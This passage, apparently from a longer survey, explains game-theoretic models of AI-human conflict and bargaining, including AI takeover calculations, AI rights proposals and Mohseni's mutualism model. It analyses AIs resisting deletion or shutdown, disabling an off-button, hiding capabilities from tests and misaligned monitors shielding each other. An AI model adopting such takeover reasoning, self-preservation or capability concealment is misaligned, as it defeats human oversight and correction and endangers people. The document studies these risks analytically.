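Taking away the bystander's last choice raises the sum if the user gains enough. On the other measure, no gain for the user can make up for that loss. The assistant can still help the user as long as the bystander keeps that choice, and the last row scores highest on this measure.

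This protection weakens as the number of people grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains for *k* other people who start with 1 bit each cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the guarantee covers only one other person. If two others each rise from 1 bit to 3 while one person loses their last bit, the measure increases. To protect one person against the gains of a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and the assistant would give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

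At any setting, the assistant can still accept a smaller loss for one person in exchange for gains to others. An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, calculates how large those gains must be for ξ = 1 when people have many options. If one person loses an option, an equally powerful person must gain two to offset the loss, and someone who started with twice as many options must gain five. The assistant would also tend to divide resources equally, unless power rises much faster than resources do.

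Heitzig and Potham acknowledge several side effects. The robot might give people false beliefs about each other if accurate ones would make them less able to reach their goals. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help for good. It could also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham suggest that these effects may be acceptable where they increase people's power overall, but this relies on the robot correctly modeling how people behave and what they might want.

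No experiment has yet tested the proposal on the problem that Yang and colleagues found. The 2025 version included a simulation with only one human and a robot that did not know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped aside. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, with methods for larger worlds planned as future work. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove their results for one person and a robot, and describe them as a base for later work on several people who each have private goals.

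## Fighting or trading with AIs that have other goals

The assistants in the previous section had no aims of their own, so people had nothing to negotiate with them. An AI that wants land, energy or computers for its own purposes might fight people for them or strike a deal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), studies this choice with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed to explain why states sometimes fight even though fighting is destructive.

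He considers AIs that have goals conflicting with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker AIs could not fight humanity effectively, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain.

### Why a costly war is not zero-sum

Suppose an AI and humanity dispute a prize worth 100. The AI has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI can then expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from war, and humanity can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

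| Outcome | AI | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (expected) | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Split that barely satisfies the AI | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Split in the middle | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Split that barely satisfies people | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Any split that gives the AI between 60 and 80 units leaves both sides better off than war. The prize is fixed, so during negotiations each unit the AI gains is one that people lose. But the game as a whole is not zero-sum, because war leaves less to share.

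The range of acceptable splits is 20 wide, equal to the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If those losses were smaller, the range would shrink. If the AI became stronger, the range would shift in its favour. At a 90 per cent chance of victory, the AI would insist on at least 80, and people would accept as little as nothing, because war, their disagreement point, would be worth nothing to them.

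In Goldstein's own version, war destroys a share *d* of the prize instead of taking a fixed amount from each side. If the AI's chance of winning is *p*, it expects *p*(1 − *d*) of the prize from war and people expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.2, the AI expects 56% of the prize and people expect 24%, so both sides do better than war under any split that gives the AI between 56% and 76%.

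### When the two sides disagree about who would win

These calculations assume that both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, but people put theirs at 60 per cent instead of 30. The AI still wants at least 60 and people now want at least 50, so no split of 100 can satisfy both.

The two sides can disagree somewhat about their chances of winning and still reach a deal. If people put their chance at 45 per cent, they want at least 35 per cent of the prize. The other side wants 60, so the two demands add up to 95 per cent and can both be met. A deal becomes impossible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 per cent, and the excess is greater than their combined losses from war as a share of the prize.

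Goldstein expects the odds of victory in a first war between people and AIs to be unusually hard to estimate, because it would have no precedent. Developers measure an AI's abilities with tests, and nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of military victory. The fighting might take place largely in computer networks, where there is little experience to draw on, and biological weapons would not work on machines.

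Goldstein also needs reasons to expect disagreement, because two parties can find a question equally hard and still reach the same answer. He suggests that AIs may analyse evidence in ways that people do not. Each side may also bluff, which works better when the truth is hard to check. Many people also doubt that AIs could ever be more than docile tools, and may treat their own victory as certain. In the example, people who were certain of winning would demand 90 of the 100, and the AI would rather fight than accept the remaining 10.

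### Promises that a stronger AI would not keep

War can break out even if both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a prize of 100, and whoever wins a war in the first round takes both prizes. Each side again loses 10 if they fight. The AI's chance of winning is 30 per cent in the first round, but if there is no war, it rises to 90 per cent in the second.

| Course of events | People's total | AI's total |
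|---|---|---|
| War in the first round | 130 | 50 |
| Peace, with people taking all of the first prize and 20 of the second | 120 | 80 |
| Peace, with people taking all of the first prize and 40 of the second | 140 | 60 |

Both sides prefer the last deal to war. But by the second round the AI could get 80 by fighting, so it would not settle for the 60 it had promised to accept. People can therefore count on at most 20 in the second round. Even if the AI gives them the whole first prize, their total is 120, which is less than they would get by attacking while they are still strong.

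This is a commitment problem, meaning that a deal exists that would benefit both sides, but one of them could not be trusted to keep it. Whether this prevents peace depends on the size of the shift. If the AI's chance rose only to 50 per cent, people could be sure of at least 40 in the second round, because they could get that much by fighting. The AI could then keep the peace by letting them have a little over 90 of the first prize.

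Goldstein thinks a large shift in power is likely because AIs improve predictably as developers use more data and computation, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and increasingly help to build their successors. He cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often reach a peaceful bargain when power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are more dangerous. His historical parallel is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from acquiring a weapon that would change the balance of power.

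Some disputes are hard to settle because the thing in dispute is a source of power. An AI that agrees to keep an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and so do people who agree to let an AI improve itself. Either compromise changes each side's odds of winning a fight, and the compromise was based on those odds.

Goldstein also explains how a war, once begun, could escalate. He gives each side a choice between limited and total war.

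| | AI limits the war | AI wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| **People limit the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **People wage total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side prefers to show restraint only if it expects the other to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that human enemies settle on conspicuous limits, such as a coast, a border or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits tend to work when both sides have something similar to lose. But AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing human ones, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

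Goldstein argues that the conditions that usually keep human rivals at peace may be missing between humans and AIs, though he doesn't estimate the chance of war. His strongest argument is about shifting power, because it doesn't depend on either side making a mistake. He proposes measuring AI abilities better, capping how fast they grow, and perhaps giving AIs a physical territory, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. He also suggests trade, which would give both sides more to lose from war.

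### The prisoner's dilemma under present law

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib develop the idea of trade in a separate article, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They begin with current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and the AI cannot own anything or hold anyone to a promise.

A company has good reason to replace an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The first AI has good reason to resist, since it cannot achieve its goals once deleted. Because the police and the government would support the company, the AI has a reason to disable them too.

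Salib and Goldstein reduce this to a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For people, this includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Each cell lists people's payoff first.

| | AI ignores people | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People ignore the AI** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
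| **People attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Attacking gets you 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores you, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In the only Nash equilibrium, both attack and each gets a third of what it would have if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier game of farming and arming and many of the contests over apples.

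The figures are invented, and only their order matters. They assume that a surprise attack benefits the attacker, that attacking is easier than defending, and that war wastes the most when both sides attack. If a lone attacker got 2,500 instead of 5,000, peace would also be an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation, and choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

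Unlike in the bargaining model, the two sides in this game cannot negotiate. Leaving out negotiation is reasonable under present law, because an AI without rights has no legal way to make a deal binding.

### Why punishments and protections may not be enough

Threatening an AI with punishment would not change the outcome, because the AI already expects people to delete it. A ban on deleting AIs looks more promising. Salib and Goldstein suppose that people would then exploit the AI instead of destroying it, and that the AI would either obey or attack. If it obeys, it gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500.

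This can prevent a war. Obeying gives the AI more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and exploiting the AI gives people more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone. But the two sides are now dividing a fixed total of 5,000. If the total were 3,999, people could not give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000, so the ban would fail.

People would also be tempted to repeal the ban, since any gain for the AI leaves them worse off. An AI that expected this would again have a reason to attack first.

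### How small trades could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm.

People and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side broke it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing time in return for designing a vaccine.

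Without enforcement, even a small exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both keep their word and 1 if neither does. If only one keeps its word, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. With a contract, the injured party can sue the cheater, and Salib and Goldstein assume that both then end up with 2. Each side now does better by keeping its word, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other side does the same, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side cheats.

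The other two rights make the contracts worth having. Without property rights, people could confiscate whatever an AI earned. Without the right to sue for harm, they could force it to accept their terms by threatening to destroy it.

A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade many times and can attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001. In the long run, the choice between trading and attacking looks like this:

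| | AI trades | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People trade** | Over 5,000 each | 0, 5,000 |
| **People attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Once AIs have these rights, each side does best by trading if it expects the other to trade. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, however, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Rights therefore don't guarantee peace. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting them early, while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous. People would then be giving up value they could have taken by force, which would credibly signal that they meant to cooperate.

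The result also depends on how much each side cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required, but that is true only for very patient agents. With a discount factor of γ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds the 5,000 needed to outweigh attacking only if γ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the series is worth 3,000, so no number of trades would be enough. If the two sides traded once a day, an agent that discounted the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would prefer to attack. With larger gains from each trade, less patient agents would also prefer to trade.

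A known end date would also threaten peace. Once the remaining trades were worth less than an attack, each side would have a reason to strike, and the other would expect it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful equilibrium requires a game with no fixed last round.

Some evidence for the proposal comes from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But all these cases involve people, who have similar abilities and cannot copy themselves, so this evidence only modestly supports a claim about AIs.

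### What the proposal does not cover

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power. People can control weaker AIs without granting them rights. Losing its contracts would not deter an AI that had nothing to gain from trade and could defeat humanity while giving up almost nothing.

The greatest danger is that an AI with moderate power could use its rights to become much stronger. It might trade peacefully for years, buy computers or weapons with the proceeds, and attack once it had nothing left to fear. People would be sure to lose that war, though they might have won the earlier one that the rights prevented.

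To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight, or to spend their money on weapons or political influence, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. They would also have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Fines would depend on how much an offence helped the AI become impossible to govern, even if it had done no harm yet. These penalties could deter an AI with property because it would have something to lose, but they would have no effect on an AI that expected to be deleted anyway.

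They conclude that where AI rights make a difference, those rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This conclusion relies heavily on the prisoner's dilemma, in which war is practically certain without rights, so the worst that rights can do is delay it. If people and AIs would probably have stayed at peace anyway, for instance because a surprise attack was unlikely to benefit the attacker, rights would help less and the risk of strengthening the AI would matter more.

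### When would an AI gain by taking over?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, approaches the same problem from the AI's side. His AI earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it is running. People shut it down with probability *p* at each step, unless it takes over. A takeover always succeeds, costs the AI a one-off amount *C*, and removes the risk of shutdown for good. With a discount factor of γ, the two options are worth

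cooperating: 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

taking over: γ/(1 − γ) − *C*

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is the reward the AI loses by taking over. The AI therefore gains from a takeover if *C* is less than 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, gains only if *C* is less than about 3.7.

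Saklakov then adds people's response. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, and they know what it stands to gain. He concludes that a stable peace is possible only if the AI would lose by taking over. Otherwise people have a reason to strike first, and so does the AI. (If the AI would neither gain nor lose, peace is technically still an equilibrium, but there is nothing to hold it in place.)

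Saklakov's main remedy is alignment. An AI that cares enough about not harming people will assign an enormous penalty to a takeover, whatever the risk of shutdown. Salib and Goldstein would leave the AI's goals unchanged and seek peace by making cooperation more valuable. We can compare the two approaches by adding trade to Saklakov's model. Suppose a takeover carries a penalty of 20, so that it is worth 79 to the AI. If a takeover would end trade, then trade would keep the peace only if it raised the AI's reward per step by more than 57 per cent, because 50.25 × 1.57 is about 79.

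The table shows how other changes would affect the same AI.

| Change | Cooperating | Taking over | Does the AI gain by taking over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 79.0 | Yes |
| Trade doubles its reward until it takes over | 100.5 | 79.0 | No |
| Risk of shutdown falls from 1% to 0.2% per step | 83.5 | 79.0 | No |
| Takeover succeeds only 70% of the time, and failure means shutdown | 50.3 | 49.3 | No |

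A lower risk of shutdown can therefore bring peace without any trade, as a ban on deletion might, but only if the AI believes the risk will stay low. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that takeovers always succeed. In the last row, which uses the 70 per cent chance of victory from the first example, this AI would narrowly prefer to cooperate.

Saklakov's model has no bargaining, so people cannot offer an AI a deal to give up a takeover it would gain from. In Goldstein's model, they could offer it a larger share, but this would work only if both sides could trust the deal to last, which is the same commitment problem as before.

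### Comparative advantage

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to sell. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, they could still have something to sell even if AIs were better at every task, because the gains from trade depend on how much of one good each side gives up to produce another.

| | Food per hour | Chips per hour | Chips given up for one unit of food |
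|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The AI is ten times better than the person at producing food and fifty times better at making chips. Suppose they trade one unit of food for five chips. The person spends an hour producing the food and gets five chips instead of the two they could have made in that time. The AI gives up five chips for the food, whereas producing it itself would have meant making ten fewer chips. Both sides gain, as they would at any exchange rate between two and ten chips per unit of food.

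A more capable AI does not necessarily have less use for the person. If it learned to make 1,000 chips an hour but could still produce only 10 units of food, it would give up 100 chips for each unit of food it produced, so it could offer the person much more for food. If it then became ten times better at producing food, it would again give up only ten chips per unit.

### When displacement pays more than trade

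The calculation compares trading with not trading, and assumes that the person will be there either way, with enough land and energy to live on. An AI might instead compare trading with using that land and energy for its own goals.

Suppose the person works eight hours a day and produces eight units of food, and the resources that sustain them could instead run the AI for one extra hour a day.

| What happens to the resources | AI's daily gain, in chips |
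|---|---|
| They sustain the person, who sells food for five chips a unit | 40 |
| They sustain the person, who sells food for two chips a unit | 64 |
| They sustain the person, who works for nothing | 80 |
| They run the AI for another hour | 100 |

The AI and the person would both be better off trading than not trading, as comparative advantage predicts. But the AI would gain even more by displacing the person and taking the resources, because these are worth more to it than the person's labour, even if that labour were free.

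Whether this harms the person depends on who owns the resources. If the person owns them and the law protects their property, the AI has to make an offer, and could pay up to 100 chips a day. Someone with another place to live might accept. If the AI can seize the land, or if the person was only renting it and can no longer afford the rent, the person is left with nothing. Salib and Goldstein note that selling resources to AIs can keep the peace only until the resources are sold. After that, peace requires people's labour to be worth more than it costs to sustain them.

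### Will human work still be worth paying for?

The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could still have well-paid work even if AIs become better than them at everything. AI needs computing power, which human labour does not, and however much computing power there is, whatever is used for one task can't be used for another.

In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 worth of care in the same time. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it as a doctor means giving up $2,000 worth of engineering to gain $1,000 worth of care. It makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the person to see the patient, which together produce $2,200.

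Many readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that cheaper AI would make society richer and so increase demand for AI's most valuable uses. Computing power would still be worth more in those uses than in the least valuable jobs. Econlib, an economics website, adds that chips are approaching physical limits. Transistor gates are now around 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate would be about 0.34 nanometres wide, which leaves room for roughly a 140-fold increase in density.

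Smith grants an important exception. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed when motor vehicles arrived, because people had more profitable uses for the land and labour that horses required. Energy could be the scarce resource for people and AIs. If it can easily be turned into more computing power, AI owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could no longer afford fuel or food.

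He considers this unlikely for two reasons. Chip factories are limited by much more than energy, and their cost has tended to double every four years. Governments would also probably step in before people starved, by taxing AI owners or limiting how much energy they could use. But the physical limits on chips are less reassuring than they seem, because if chips can't get much denser, anyone who wants more computing power has to build more of them and run them using land and electricity that people also need.

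When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, Smith put more emphasis on the exception. He wrote that the real economic danger was AI consuming too much land and energy, rather than taking all the jobs, and he called for laws to keep data centres from using more than people can spare. His case for human work therefore depends partly on a political decision to protect the resources people need.

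Smith's argument also assumes that people own the AIs and receive the profits. He lists AIs demanding ownership of themselves as a separate worry. Salib and Goldstein apply his reasoning to that situation. They imagine an AI that only wants to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its computers and save its own computing power for the search. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They add that a more powerful AI might invent a plentiful source of energy, which would remove the conflict, but nothing guarantees that it would do so before energy ran short.

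### A little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against expecting a superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone just because the solar system has so much else to offer. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, letting sunlight through to Earth would mean leaving a gap of about 0.000000045 per cent of the total area and losing that share of their income. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to anyone who asks. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI's having little to lose by sparing Earth is no reason to expect it to do so.

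The analogy is evidence against the idea that abundance alone will protect people. It does not show that an AI that cared about them even slightly would refuse, and in the earlier factory example, a tiny amount of concern was enough to make the agent return the key.

People could also offer to pay for the sunlight, as Yudkowsky considers. The payment would have to be worth more to the AI than the energy it could collect by closing the gap. That energy would be a minute fraction of the AI's income, but everything people could produce with it might be worth even less to the AI.

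## Bargaining when AI no longer needs people

People can trade with an AI only while they have something it would be worse off without. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that people and AI will form what biologists call a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both partners, because each will need the other. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, modelled what happens to people as they have less to offer. He argues that the AI's need for people will fade, and that people will then do as well as they did before AI only if the AI cares about them.

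### One unit of resources

In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x*, and the AI gets the rest.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | How productive resources are in people's hands (1 before AI, more with it) |
| κ | The AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources |
| x̄ | The share that sustains the human labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI uses |
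| θ | The AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity it keeps if people get less than x̄ |
| α | The AI's care for people, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails |
| *c* | The AI's loss if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its highest possible output (γ in the paper) |
| *p* | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, which covers advantages such as patience and speed |

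The payoffs are

people's payoff = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

AI's output = κ(1 − *x*) if *x* is at least x̄, and θκ(1 − *x*) otherwise

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × AI's output + α × people's payoff

Suppose x̄ is 0.1 and AI makes resources four times as productive in people's hands, so *s* = 4. Before AI, people had all the resources and a payoff of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With *s* = 4, a quarter of the resources gives them the same payoff, so their break-even share, x_h, is 0.25.

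The AI also needs a baseline, and Mohseni uses what it would produce with all the resources and no help from people. Such an AI could not have come into being without people, but the comparison is only about production.

### When exchange can benefit both sides

An AI that doesn't care about people (α = 0) gives them resources only to keep up its own productivity. Without them it produces θκ. With them it produces κ(1 − *x*), provided they get at least x̄. It therefore gains from working with them if

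κ(1 − *x*) > θκ, which means *x* < 1 − θ

People gain if *x* is above x_h. Some share benefits both sides if and only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

In the example, θ must therefore be below 0.75. The condition doesn't depend on capability because κ multiplies the AI's output equally with and without people. The table shows some possible splits for an AI with θ = 0.5 and κ = 10, which would produce 5 without people.

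| People's share | People's payoff | AI's payoff | Who is above their baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 9.0 | Only the AI |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 7.5 | Only the AI (people break even) |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 6.0 | Both |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 5.0 | Only people (the AI breaks even) |

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. It implies that people add something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1, but the condition requires them to add more than a quarter of it. Competition among AIs for human partners can raise people's share only to 1 − θ, at which point the winning AI gains nothing from the partnership.

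Higher human productivity makes the condition easier to meet. If *s* rises to 8, people need only an eighth of the resources, and exchange can benefit both sides until θ reaches 0.875. Above *s* = 10 the limit stays at 0.9, because human labour and infrastructure still require a tenth of the resources.

### Why a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off

Even when a split that benefits both sides exists, the two sides may agree on a different one. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if talks failed. For people, that can be less than what they had before AI. With δ = 0.5, people would get about 0.32 if talks failed, so they would accept a share of 0.10, which gives them 0.33. This agreement avoids a fight, and no other split is better for both sides, but it leaves people with only about half of what they had before AI.

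To predict the split, Mohseni uses a version of Nash's bargaining solution. The parties choose the share that maximises

(people's gain over their disagreement point)^(1 − *p*) × (the AI's gain over its own)^*p*

For the same AI, with δ = 0.5 and no cost of conflict to the AI, the results are as follows.

| AI's bargaining power *p* | People's share | People's payoff (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
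| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Close to 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

If talks fail, people can end up with less than they used to have even without a war, because an AI could outbid them for land, energy and materials.

Mohseni illustrates the transition with a hypothetical path, not a forecast, along which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, as does the amount people would lose from conflict. On this path, people fall below their baseline when θ is only about 0.34. At that point the AI still relies on them for most of its productivity, but it has enough bargaining power to keep most of the gains.

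People have another source of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. A share that the AI accepts and that leaves people above their baseline then exists if

max(x̄, x_h) < 1 − θ + *c*

For a fully independent AI, people would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. If they can destroy 3 units, *c* is 0.3 when κ = 10, which is enough, but only 0.03 when κ = 100. A relationship that depends only on this threat isn't a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

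### How much care would be enough?

Suppose the AI no longer needs people (θ = 1) and they cannot threaten it. Giving them a share *x* costs the AI (1 − α)κ*x* in weighted output, and the AI gains α times people's payoff. For κ = 10 and the break-even share of 0.25, the gain exceeds the cost if

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 2.5

This requires α to be at least 0.80. For κ = 100, the cost is ten times higher and α must be at least 0.98. A larger share would not lower the requirement, because people's payoff has diminishing returns. These minimums hold for any method of bargaining. They rise to 0.87 and 0.99 if the AI has all the bargaining power.

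The figures depend on the units. If people's payoff were on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the AI that needed an α of 0.80 would need only 0.04, with the same preferences. In any units, though, the required α approaches 1 as κ grows if *s* stays the same.

An AI that cares about a poor substitute for people's real payoff gives that payoff less weight in bargaining. If the AI's care has a nominal weight (α) of 0.9 but responds only half as strongly to people's real payoff, it bargains like an AI with an α of 0.82. An incomplete objective would have this effect.

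### Bargaining with an AI that will soon be stronger

In a two-period version of the model, people can stop the AI's development after the first period and keep the first deal. They will do so if they expect the second deal to be worse for them, even when some other deal would leave both sides better off than stopping. The same commitment problem can start a war when power is shifting. If the AI could commit in advance to the second-period split, people would stop its development only when no deal would leave both sides better off than stopping.

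Moderate care for people on the AI's part can make the problem worse. Mohseni computed an example in which capability rises from 2 to 100, and tried many values for the AI's later independence and bargaining power. When the AI had no care for people, they stopped development wastefully in 65 per cent of cases. When its level of care, α, was 0.8, the figure was 86 per cent, because the AI's care had given people all the resources in the first period, so they had more to lose. The figure fell to 43 per cent at α = 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

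People must also know how capable the AI is. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs are not too common. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, and tests expose a third of the AIs that hide their abilities. A capable AI will then hide them if doing so reduces its payoff by less than about 6.7. An AI that cares about people has at least as strong an incentive to hide, so hiding is not evidence of bad goals. Mohseni concludes that a rule for stopping AIs should not depend on capability alone. He also recommends securing commitments early, since later ones will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

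### Selection among AI variants

The results so far treat the AI as a single party, but developers copy, modify and retire AI systems. Suppose aligned variants leave a quarter of their resources to people, while misaligned ones leave nothing. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned ones will outgrow the aligned ones unless something penalises them, such as a fine, a loss of customers or a developer's decision to retire them.

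If a misaligned variant loses half its resources when caught, monitors have to catch it more than half the time to stop it spreading. This is harder if the monitors come from the same AI population and misaligned ones don't report each other. If the detection rate would be 90 per cent with only aligned monitors, misaligned variants die out when they start below 44 per cent of the population and take over when they start above it. Drawing monitors from outside the population avoids this tipping point.

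One well-aligned AI would not be enough either. When several AIs care about people, each would rather another AI provided the resources to support them. An AI that cares too little keeps more for itself and grows faster, until the generous AIs no longer control enough resources to make up the difference. Mohseni proves that people's share then falls to x_h or lower in finite time.

This argument treats the spread of AI systems as natural selection, but developers choose which variants to copy, so the process is more like breeding domestic animals. The model can represent those choices as penalties, but it doesn't show how often developers would pick the generous variant.

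### Which people keep their leverage

An AI that depends on human work may not depend on any particular person. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut each other until whichever group supplies it gets only its disagreement payoff. Each group can end up below its baseline even when the AI could not do without human work. To avoid this, people must control something the AI can't get elsewhere, for example by selling it jointly.

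In a computed example, an elite of 5 per cent of people controls the chips and other inputs that the AI depends on. The elite stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. To stay above its own baseline, the majority needs the AI's level of care, α, to be 0.81 when θ is 0.5. However, Mohseni also assumed that the majority has less bargaining power and loses more from conflict. With the elite's values for both parameters, the majority would need no care at θ = 0.5.

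When the majority has the weaker position, people can gain on average even though most of them lose. Control over computing hardware may protect humanity's leverage over AI, but whoever holds that control benefits first.

### What the theorems prove and what they assume

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Without care, both sides can gain only if θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h) | Proved |
| The care required never falls as θ, δ or *p* rises | Proved |
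| θ, δ and *p* rise as AI becomes more capable | Assumed |
| The damage people can do shrinks relative to the AI's output | Assumed |
| The care required approaches 1 as capability grows | Proved for insatiable goals |
| Misaligned variants spread unless expected penalties are high enough | Proved if variants that keep more resources grow faster |

A goal is insatiable in Mohseni's sense if, as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI rises without limit relative to its value to people at their break-even share. Wanting more of everything is not enough. An AI that learns to make ten times as many paperclips from an acre must also give the larger output ten times as much weight against people's welfare. The theorems on POWER offer some support for the idea that most goals benefit from more resources, but not for this further condition.

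Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, once assuming that the value of goals grows with capability and once assuming that it doesn't, to see how much depends on that assumption.

| | Value grows with capability | Value does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides gain without care | 37% | 37% |
| Both gain if α is somewhere below 0.9 | 21% | 63% |
| Both gain only if α is 0.9 or more | 42% | 0% |

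The percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities, but they show that near-perfect alignment is necessary only if goals are insatiable. Some care is still necessary in most of the other cases.

The assumption that AI will grow more independent of people may also be wrong. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, as they have after earlier automation, and θ might never get close to 1. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both what AI can do and how much of the labour, chips and power it needs still requires people.

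### Would an AI that needs nothing from people harm them?

Barnett (2024) supports legal rights for AIs in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. In the comments on the post, he argues that in a future where human labour hardly matters, harming people would become easier but also less worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers almost never obstruct anyone's plans today, so few people have a reason to act against them.

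Barnett acknowledges that people harm wild animals without meaning to, for example by clearing forests. But he expects people to fare better than animals because people can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities to keep up with AIs. AIs might also adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents, since each could one day be weaker than its successors.

The commenter Steven Byrnes replies that AIs without any built-in respect for norms would follow norms only if someone could enforce them. In his view, a bargain with such AIs could amount to extortion. As people became less able to resist, the AIs might eventually offer them a painless death in return for not fighting. Even that would be a Pareto improvement over a war that people were sure to lose.

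Barnett doubts that extortion would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. In Mohseni's model, this depends on δ, which is zero if an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have. In that case, people keep their baseline. Mohseni accepts this but adds that an AI with an insatiable goal would want people's resources too.

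People may also want more than material comfort. Suppose they care equally about what they consume and about being able to correct the AI, and no amount of consumption would make up for losing that ability completely. Then even an AI whose goal is fully satisfied will refuse to be corrected unless it cares somewhat about people. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the minimum α is 0.17 when people would correct it one time in ten, and 0.64 when they would correct it nine times in ten.

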